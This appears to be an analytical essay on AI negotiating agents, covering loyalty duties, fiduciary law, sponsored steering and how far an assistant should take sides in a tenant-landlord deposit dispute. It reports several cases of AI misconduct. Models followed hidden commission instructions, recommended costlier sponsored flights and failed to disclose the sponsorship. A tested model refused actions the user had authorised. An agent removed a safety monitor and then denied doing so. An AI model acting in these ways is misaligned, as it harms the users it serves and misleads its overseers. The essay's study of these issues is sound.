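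The duty to stay within the user's authority seems to be the easiest to enforce. Liu added ordinary code that checked an agent's binding steps, and it removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did not stop the agent from disclosing private information, because it did not read the agent's messages. A developer can therefore make an agent wait for the user's approval without trusting the model's judgment, but still depends on the model to keep the lowest offer the user would accept out of a persuasive letter.

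Even an agent that keeps its principal's secrets and asks for approval can bargain badly. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had agents arrange meetings and buy products for a user, and measured the fraction of the available value they secured. In the buying tasks, this fraction is the buyer's bargaining share. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed the deal, but their average share was at or close to zero. In the car example, that would mean paying about 20,000.

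A second score measured the agent's process by comparing each step with what a sensible negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of the buying tasks. The other three models mostly bargained carefully but still got poor prices in about 90% of their buying tasks. Telling the agents to fight for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 and the others' by less.

The set-up may explain part of this. The seller always spoke first, with a price above the most the buyer would pay, and Gemini 3 Flash played every seller. It did very well as a seller and very badly as a buyer, so the role seems to matter more than the model's ability. A person buying from a business usually hears the seller's price first too, and a duty of diligence that covers only the agent's effort would do little for her.

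Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, is working on rules for such agents. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* describes a loyal agent as one that puts the user's interests above those of any counterparty. According to Liu, Consumer Reports' LoyaltyEval project draws a handbook of loyalty rules from legal sources and tests whether a language model acting as judge can spot violations in invented scenarios. Liu and Microsoft instead test the negotiators. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* sets out plans with Consumer Reports to use such a judge on agents' interactions and to develop a neutral rating service.

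Ratings of agents would help novices most, because novices make too few deals to compare agents themselves. But AI judges are not yet dependable. When Li and Shi had two models judge the same negotiations, the models agreed perfectly on clear cases but hardly more often than chance on the borderline behaviour of one small model.

### When the other side pays

In all these tests, the agent had no reason to favour the other side. A company that provides an agent may have one if it sells advertising or earns a commission on sales. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, note that OpenAI has begun to place advertisements in ChatGPT. They list seven situations in which a provider's income could lead an assistant to act against its user's interest, such as by recommending a more expensive sponsored product, hiding a sponsored product's flaws, or sending the user to a paid service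 for something the assistant could have done itself.

In one study, 23 models acted as flight-booking assistants. Instructions that the customer could not see encouraged them to favour certain airlines that paid commission. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

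On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers whose occupations suggested wealth and 49% of those whose occupations suggested poverty. Poorer customers got better treatment, but only because the models were guessing how much each person could afford to lose. Even models that resisted the sponsorship rarely disclosed it. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in 98% of the trials that tested for disclosure.

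Wu and colleagues wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so their figures don't describe how OpenAI or anyone else runs its advertisements. In their tests, though, a sentence or two of hidden text was enough to make many models act against the customer's interests.

Suppose two dealers offer the car buyer equivalent cars, one at 18,000 and the other at 18,600, and the second pays her assistant's provider 300 for each sale. If the assistant recommends the second dealer, she loses 600 so the provider can gain 300. If it then haggled faithfully, kept her limit secret and asked before accepting, it would still pass Liu's checks, because the harm happened before the bargaining began.

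Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, apply the duty of loyalty to hidden instructions like these. A shop's own chatbot can favour the shop's products without a conflict, because the shop is its principal. But if a platform offers people a shopping agent with hidden instructions to withhold cheaper options from them, the agent is working partly for the platform, which would be a breach of loyalty for a human agent.

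A human agent could take the commission only after telling the client about it in enough detail for her to judge it. A general notice that answers may include advertising would probably not be enough. The US Federal Trade Commission already treats some hidden sponsorship as deceptive, such as a ranking that looks objective but depends on payment.

A provider that carries no advertising can still have a conflict of interest if the buyer and the dealer both use its agents, because it then holds both sides' bargaining limits. Human agents who act for both parties must tell each one that they also act for the other, and must deal fairly with both.

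### Information fiduciaries

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for designing chatbots as fiduciaries and traces fiduciary duties to unequal expertise. A patient can't check a doctor's advice, so the law requires the doctor to act in the patient's interest. By this reasoning, a first-time buyer has a stronger claim to a loyal assistant than an experienced one, because she is less able to notice bad advice.

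In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, the law professor Jack Balkin (2016) had already proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors, lawyers and accountants do. He was concerned with personal data, but his proposal is an even better fit for an assistant that knows its user's bargaining limit.

Khan and Pozen (2019) made the best-known objection to treating companies as fiduciaries for their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, and spelled it out in *Symposium*, a post introducing the article. They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. If only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. Users also can't give informed consent, they argued, to arrangements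 they don't understand. Khan and Pozen also feared that a fiduciary law would make regulators complacent about the companies' business model and market dominance, which they saw as the main source of the harm.

Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that the claimed conflict with shareholders rests on a misreading of corporate law. Directors must ensure that their company obeys the law, so if a statute created duties to users, directors would have to comply even if that reduced profit. Asset managers such as BlackRock already owe loyalty to their clients while their directors owe it to shareholders. In Tuch's view, a strong incentive to exploit customers is a reason to impose the duty. He accepted that the objection showed a need to specify how far the duties would go, and that strict duties might force companies to give up some income.

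Tuch answers the legal objection better than the economic one. An asset manager's clients can compare its returns with the market's, but the car buyer may never learn that a cheaper car was available. A duty will do little to restrain a company that profits from breaking it if few people can tell when it has been broken. The economic objection is therefore strongest against assistants that earn money from sellers, and weaker against those that users pay for.

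Khan and Pozen also pointed out that Facebook gives its users access to a network, not individual expert advice, and does not need their secrets to do so. That argument carries less weight against a bargaining assistant, which does give individual advice and needs to know the user's limit. But their worry about complacency remains, because even with a perfectly loyal assistant, the insurer would still write the policy and the landlord would still choose among applicants.

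### The current legal position

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for a Stanford project on loyal agents, Greenwood (2026) found that existing law does not settle whether AI agents owe fiduciary duties. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons. Under that definition, the software could not be the agent, but the company behind it might be if it had agreed to act for the user.

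Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none accepted duties of loyalty. The companies warn that answers may be wrong, tell people not to rely on them as professional advice, and limit their own liability. Paying for a better version generally doesn't change this. OpenAI's terms for business customers also explicitly state that the parties are not each other's agents.

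Confidentiality is uncertain too. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York held that neither lawyer-client privilege nor the related protection for case preparation covered material a defendant had prepared on his own initiative with the consumer version of Claude. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a court in Michigan did protect material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with AI. A tenant who types her lowest acceptable figure into a chatbot during a dispute therefore can't be sure it would stay private if the case reached court.

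Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, a role the consumer services avoid, because lawyers could not otherwise safely give them clients' information. Greenwood proposes that makers of consumer agents take on the same role by contract, promising specific things that a tester can check, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without telling the user. A company could make these promises even if it built its agent on another company's model.

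Greenwood tested the idea by giving GPT-4o-mini a contract of this kind and running it through 47 scenarios. It passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In some of its failures it refused to do things the user had authorised, as the over-cautious models did in PrincipalBench. It passed the only three scenarios that involved a conflict of interest, but three are too few to establish that it would resist a seller's money in general.

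## How partisan an assistant should be when the other side is stronger

An assistant that kept promises like Greenwood's would be loyal to whoever used it. Few people would object to one that bargains hard for a tenant against a company with thousands of flats. But the company can use the same assistant, which would then bargain hard against the tenant.

There are four main positions on how an assistant should handle unequal bargaining power. It could work equally hard for every user, within the limits of honesty and the law. It could do more for the weaker side, or help both sides find a better deal without favouring either. Or it could refuse some of the help a stronger party wants when pressing its advantage.

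### A deposit seen from both ends

The tenant from the last section wants her $1,000 deposit back and leaves the country in three weeks. Her landlord, a large company, says it will spend the money on repainting. Suppose each side also knows something that hurts its case. She burned a worktop, which would cost $150 to repair, and the landlord hasn't noticed. The landlord's move-in inspection report shows that the marks on the walls were already there. If both facts came out, she would get back $850.

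The law often favours tenants in such disputes. In California, for example, a landlord has 21 days to return the deposit or send an itemised list of deductions, and can't charge for ordinary wear. If the landlord acted in bad faith, a court can award the tenant additional damages of up to twice the deposit. There is an experience gap, because the company's staff know these rules and the tenant probably doesn't, and a power gap, because the company can wait until she has gone.

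### Equal loyalty to every user

The best-known model for equal loyalty is the trial lawyer. Defending Queen Caroline before the House of Lords in 1820, Henry Brougham said that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client. The usual defence of this attitude is that each side's lawyer looks for everything in its favour and the judge decides. A lawyer who held back because the client seemed to be in the wrong would be doing the judge's job with half the evidence.

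AI companies have another reason to avoid taking sides. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In explaining its approach, the company argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A landlord could fairly complain about getting weaker help from an assistant because a software company disapproved of landlords.

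The legal scholar Murray Schwartz argued in 1978 that lawyers who negotiate can't justify partisanship the way trial lawyers do, because no judge is there to correct a one-sided result. David Luban, a philosopher of legal ethics, argued in 1988 that all-out partisanship is easiest to justify when an individual faces the state or another powerful institution. On Luban's view, the tenant has a better claim to it than the landlord.

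Equal loyalty still constrains the landlord, because it comes with a rule against lying. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side. Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that hurt their client, but a half-truth can count as a false statement. A letter charging the tenant for marks on the walls implies that she made them, and a lawyer who had read the inspection report could hardly send it. The tenant's assistant can ask for the whole deposit without mentioning the worktop, because the landlord is responsible for finding and claiming damage, but it can't write that she left the flat undamaged.

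A landlord with a bad claim gets more help from an assistant by not uploading the inspection report than by telling it everything. The assistant then writes the letter the landlord wanted without knowingly lying, and the tenant has to find the flaw in the claim herself.

### More help for the weaker side

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that people have special responsibilities to those who are vulnerable to their actions. This supports doing more for a tenant who will lose a month's rent if her assistant misses a deadline. Help also tends to be more useful to her than to the landlord, whose staff already know deposit law.

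For the tenant, extra effort would mean answering questions she didn't know to ask. If she asked only for a polite letter, the assistant would also check whether the 21 days have passed, mention the penalty, ask for her photographs and find out whether she can sue from abroad. But a conscientious assistant committed to equal loyalty would do all this too. A good lawyer explains more to a first-time client than to a company's legal department, without being any less loyal to the company.

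An assistant can favor a tenant over a landlord only by deliberately giving the landlord less help than it could. A legal-aid lawyer with forty hours a week has to choose between clients, because an hour spent on the tenant is an hour that someone else doesn't get. An assistant can draft letters for both sides at once, so working hard for the landlord takes nothing from the help it gives the tenant. The landlord would buy a different product if the assistant held back openly, and holding back secretly would deceive the assistant's own user.

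Weaker parties are more likely to lack a good model than an assistant that works hard for them. In Anthropic's employee market, people represented by the stronger model got better prices, and a company can more easily afford the best model than a tenant can. A provider that wanted to favour weaker parties could offer its best model cheaply to tenants' unions and advice charities, which wouldn't require the model to judge anyone during a conversation.

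### Help that enlarges the deal for both

A neutral assistant looks for terms that both parties prefer. In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed doing this after the two sides have made a deal, which is what the intermediary in the last section did.

Early software for improving deals already reached had little success. Yang and Nyarko cite one study in which six of the 14 pairs that reached the stage of looking for an improvement reopened their deal, and three improved it. In another, 21 of the 163 pairs whose deals left value unclaimed improved them. These programs relied on preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and people had to bargain again to use the suggestions.

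Yang and Nyarko's language model avoided both problems by asking about preferences after the deal and writing the new terms itself. Of the 75 pairs whose results the researchers could compare, only ten rejected the new deal, and in nine of those pairs one person had accepted it.

| | Pairs without the intermediary | Pairs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement (1 to 7) | 4.90 | 5.64 |
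| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| Think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 |

In 73 of the 75 pairs, the model's proposal kept the price the two sides had already agreed on, and in the other two it lowered the price. The model mostly added terms the pairs had left out, such as when the buyer would pay (70 proposals) and who would handle and pay for the transfer (65). Only 16% of these pairs had put any such terms in their first agreement. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, since pairs without the intermediary had no comparable conversation. Nobody measured how much money the new terms were worth.

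The deposit example shows why this kind of help doesn't close a gap in power. Suppose the tenant, short of time, has settled for $500. She can't take her washing machine abroad. It is worth $200 to the landlord for the next tenant, but only $50 to her because she would have to sell it in a hurry. Being paid today instead of next month is worth $60 to her and costs the landlord nothing. If she leaves the machine and the landlord pays today, the landlord gains $200 and she gains $10. If the landlord also paid her an extra $95, each would gain $105. She would still end up with the equivalent of only $605, against the $850 that the facts support.

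The second deal must leave each party at least as well off as the first, so whoever did better in the first deal keeps those gains. Yang and Nyarko's participants still thought their agreements were fairer. That is a good result for two people of similar bargaining strength, but a tenant who went through the same process with a stronger landlord might feel better about a settlement that still cost her $350.

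A neutral party also must not let either side mistake it for an adviser. The Model Rules require a lawyer acting as a mediator to tell people without lawyers that the mediator doesn't represent them. The tenant needs that warning more than the landlord, which has its own staff to consult before accepting an offer.

### Limits on pressing an advantage

The fourth position restricts what an assistant will do for the stronger side. Another scholar of legal ethics, William Simon, argued in 1988 that a lawyer should take more responsibility for the result when the procedure is unlikely to produce a fair one. An example is a settlement between a corporation's lawyer and a tenant who has no lawyer.

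The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it and agree to it. He judged whether one side took unfair advantage of the other by comparing the price with what a competitive market would produce, where nobody can profit from one person's special difficulties. The main objection to this view is that the stronger party could usually have refused to deal at all. If it may walk away and leave the other person worse off, it seems odd to blame it for offering a deal that helps her.

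That difficulty doesn't arise with the deposit. The money is already hers, apart from what the landlord can properly deduct, so an offer of $500 takes $350 from her. A rent increase is a harder case. Suppose similar flats rent for $1,600 a month, but she would pay up to $1,800 to stay because moving would disrupt her work and her child's school. The landlord may lawfully decline to renew her lease, and she still prefers staying at $1,800. On Wertheimer's test, the $200 above the market rent comes from her difficulty in moving.

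An assistant that refuses to help a landlord estimate the most each tenant would pay might protect one tenant but would leave others worse off. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group lost 23% of their surplus, but more than 60% of them paid less than before. Refusing to set personalised prices in that experiment would have left customers better off overall, but most of them would have paid more.

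A narrower limit would rule out tactics that work only because the other side doesn't know about them. It would bar false deadlines and a letter telling the tenant that deposits are non-refundable after 30 days, because neither works if she knows the truth. It would allow a low offer, which she can recognize as low and refuse. Unfortunately, it would also allow the landlord to wait until she has left the country, which can work even if she understands the plan. So this limit addresses the experience gap but leaves most of the power gap in place. Closing the power gap takes something like California's penalty or a court that lets her appear by video.

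The four positions give this advice in the deposit dispute:

| Position | The tenant is the user | The landlord is the user |
|---|---|---|
| Equal loyalty | Cites her photographs and the law, and leaves out the burn | Offers a low settlement, but doesn't charge for marks it knows are old |
| More for the weaker side | The same, with more questions and follow-up | Answers what the staff ask |
| Neutral help | Suggests the washing machine and quick payment | Makes the same suggestion |
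| Limits on the stronger side | The same as equal loyalty | Also refuses to exploit what she doesn't know about the law |

The tenant gets nearly the same advice in every row except neutral help, which would be a poor substitute if it were all she had. The positions differ mainly in what the assistant would do for the landlord.

### Judging who is weaker

The second and fourth positions require the assistant to identify the weaker side, usually with information from only one of them. A landlord may be a company with thousands of flats or a widow letting her late husband's workshop to a firm of solicitors. OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that when a business builds a product on its model, the model may be unable to tell even whether the business and the user are different people.

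Asking users whether they are the weaker party wouldn't solve the problem. If describing oneself as weak brought better help, everyone would soon do it, just as everyone can now send a good letter. The assistant could guess from other clues, as flight-booking models did in Wu and colleagues' tests, where they steered customers towards sponsored flights more often when their occupations suggested wealth. Few people would want an assistant to use such guesses to decide how hard to fight for them.

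An assistant can detect inexperience much more easily than a weak bargaining position. A tenant who asks whether she has to pay for "wear and tear" has shown what she doesn't know, and the assistant can explain it without forming any view of her landlord. Her savings and outside options are harder to see. That favours rules an assistant can apply to the request itself without knowing who is stronger, such as refusing to invent a deadline.

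### Whether users would trust it

Lawyers keep their clients' secrets partly so that clients will tell them the truth. If the tenant thought her assistant might go easy on the landlord once it learned about the burn on the worktop, she wouldn't mention it. The assistant might then write that she left the flat in perfect condition, and the landlord could reply with a photograph of the burn. An assistant that judged its users would often have less accurate information, which would make its judgements worse.

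Users also seem to value control. In Zhu and colleagues' trading game, players preferred the advisor to the delegate, even though groups did better with the delegate. Users might be even less willing to accept an assistant that overruled them in the other side's interest.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's current Model Spec warning that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should instead raise facts or consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision with them. The landlord's assistant could point out that the inspection report undermines the claim and that a court might add a penalty. This advice is loyal to the landlord, and it may help the tenant more than a refusal would, because a landlord that drops the claim out of self-interest has no reason to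 look for a less scrupulous tool.

### The same model on both sides

A tenant and landlord may well use assistants from the same company. Separate conversations with one model needn't share anything, so the two assistants are more like two lawyers trained at the same school than one lawyer working for both sides. A lawyer can't represent both sides of a lawsuit, even if both agree, because the lawyer would know each side's secrets. With assistants, the danger comes from the provider's records and from any memory feature that lets one conversation influence the other.

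A provider with users on both sides of a negotiation can't raise everyone's share by making its agents more aggressive. If a tenant's agent wins another $50, the landlord loses $50. The provider can reduce the number of negotiations that break down and stop its agents from lying to each other. Someone choosing the provider's rules without knowing whether they would be the tenant or the landlord would have good reason to want both.

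Two agents with the same idea of fairness can still fail to reach a deal. In Xie's model, the two sides' agents use equivalent rules for dividing the surplus but have different information about what the product is worth to the buyer. In the used car example, the dealer would accept 16,000. The dealer's agent estimates that the buyer would pay 20,000, so it proposes an even split at 18,000. The buyer's agent estimates that the car is worth only 18,500 to her, so it proposes 17,250. Each proposal is fair by that agent's own estimate but asks for too much by the other's.

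Xie finds that outside verification can save such deals only if it covers the point in dispute. In the deposit case, a painter's invoice proves what the repainting cost but not who marked the walls, so the two agents could read it and still disagree as much as before. The dated inspection report would settle the question, but the landlord has every reason to withhold it unless a court or a deposit scheme requires it.

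### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. Both companies start from something close to equal loyalty and add limits to protect people on the other side.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others it deals with, and uses negotiation as an example. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It should not lie to anyone it interacts with, or mislead them with technically true statements. These rules cover Claude's own assertions, so writing a persuasive letter at a user's request isn't lying, although Claude should still consider whether the letter would harm someone. Anthropic said when it announced the constitution that it wanted Claude to handle real decisions with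 judgement and sensitivity, so it leaves many such cases to the model.

The standard therefore depends on the assistant's role. As an advisor, Claude could draft the tenant's one-sided letter for her to sign, but if it wrote to the landlord as her delegate, it would have to meet the stricter standard in every sentence.

OpenAI organised its revised Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec covers people outside the conversation mainly under care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes paying attention to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its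 AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise treat questions objectively. It can therefore argue the tenant's case if she asks for an argument, but should tell her about the worktop if she asks whether the landlord has any valid claim.

Both companies limit manipulation. Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This is close to the test of whether a tactic would still work if the other side knew about it. One of OpenAI's "red lines" bars the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left the red lines unchanged.

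The hardest case is when a landlord puts a model on its own website to deal with tenants. The tenant is then the user, but the model acts for the landlord. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude will discuss, but not turn it against the people it is talking to. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and should refuse to help treat users illegally. The landlord's Claude could therefore decline to discuss deposits, but could not falsely tell the tenant that she has no right to hers.

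Under OpenAI's chain of command, a business's instructions outrank those of its customers, within limits that OpenAI sets. Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged since the 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI acknowledged that users may not see the business's instructions or share its goals, but it gave businesses wide latitude, trusting that overly restrictive ones would lose out to competitors. That is a reasonable expectation for a shop, but a tenant can't take her deposit dispute to a different landlord's chatbot, so competition protects her least in disputes like this, where she has the fewest alternatives.

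Neither document settles every dispute like this one. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are obvious and so teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

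### Honesty towards the other side

The official comment to the Model Rules for lawyers makes an exception for bargaining, where statements about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. The tenant's lawyer may therefore say that the tenant won't take less than $800 when she would take $600. Negotiators expect such bluffs and discount them.

An assistant held to Anthropic's standard can't do this when it speaks for itself. It can refuse to discuss her limit, but it has to refuse every time. Suppose the landlord asks whether she would take $500, which is below her limit, and the assistant truthfully says no. If it then refuses to answer the same question about $650, the landlord can infer that she would accept. The assistant can still ask for $900, explain why she deserves it and turn down offers, because none of these is a claim about her limit.

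An agent that won't bluff is at a disadvantage against an opponent who does, but its honesty can give a one-time bargainer, such as a tenant, credibility she can't easily get otherwise. Galanter's repeat players have reputations that make their threats believable, and she doesn't. An agent known never to lie could make her threats believable too. If it told the landlord that she had dated photographs and had already filled in the court form, the landlord would have reason to believe it. This benefit disappears if she can edit the messages before they go out, or if the landlord can't verify which agent wrote them.

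Researchers know much less about how often agents lie to the other side than about how often they fail their users. Liu designed an AI judge to check for false claims to the counterparty, but left it out of the published figures. But Pan and colleagues' agents sometimes presented a user's flexible wishes as fixed demands, and the small model in *Used Car Salesbots?* became less honest after training that rewarded only profit. A provider that wants honest agents probably has to train for honesty directly, since training for better prices won't produce it.

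### Conduct that most of the positions share

Whichever position a provider takes, an assistant acting for the tenant should explain her rights and alternatives before she names a figure. It should tell her that the landlord can charge for the worktop but not for old marks, and that she can go to a court or deposit scheme if the landlord refuses. The landlord's assistant should explain the same law to the landlord, including the penalty.

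Each assistant should keep its own user's limit private, along with the reasons behind it. When an agent revealed a deadline or a lack of alternatives, Liu's scripted counterparty conceded at most half of the surplus above the user's original limit, so mentioning the tenant's flight could cost her money even if the assistant never gave a figure. A neutral intermediary needs to hear such facts from both sides and keep each side's facts from the other.

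None of the positions permits lying to the user or about the facts, but whether they permit bluffing is open to argument. In the tenant's case, for example, an assistant can avoid mentioning the damaged worktop or decline to answer questions about it. It can also tell her that a direct question may force her to choose between admitting the damage and dropping part of her claim.

An assistant should also recognise when a dispute needs a lawyer. Most deposit disputes don't, but a countersuit or an eviction notice usually does. The assistant should also refer tenants to a lawyer for anything they would not want a court to read, because American judges have disagreed about whether conversations with a chatbot stay private. The landlord's assistant should recommend legal advice before the landlord applies the same doubtful deduction to every departing tenant, because hundreds of small claims could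 be combined into one large one.

An assistant working for a landlord can also suggest that the tenant get a lawyer. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer can't give legal advice to someone who has no lawyer and whose interests conflict with the client's, except to advise them to get one.
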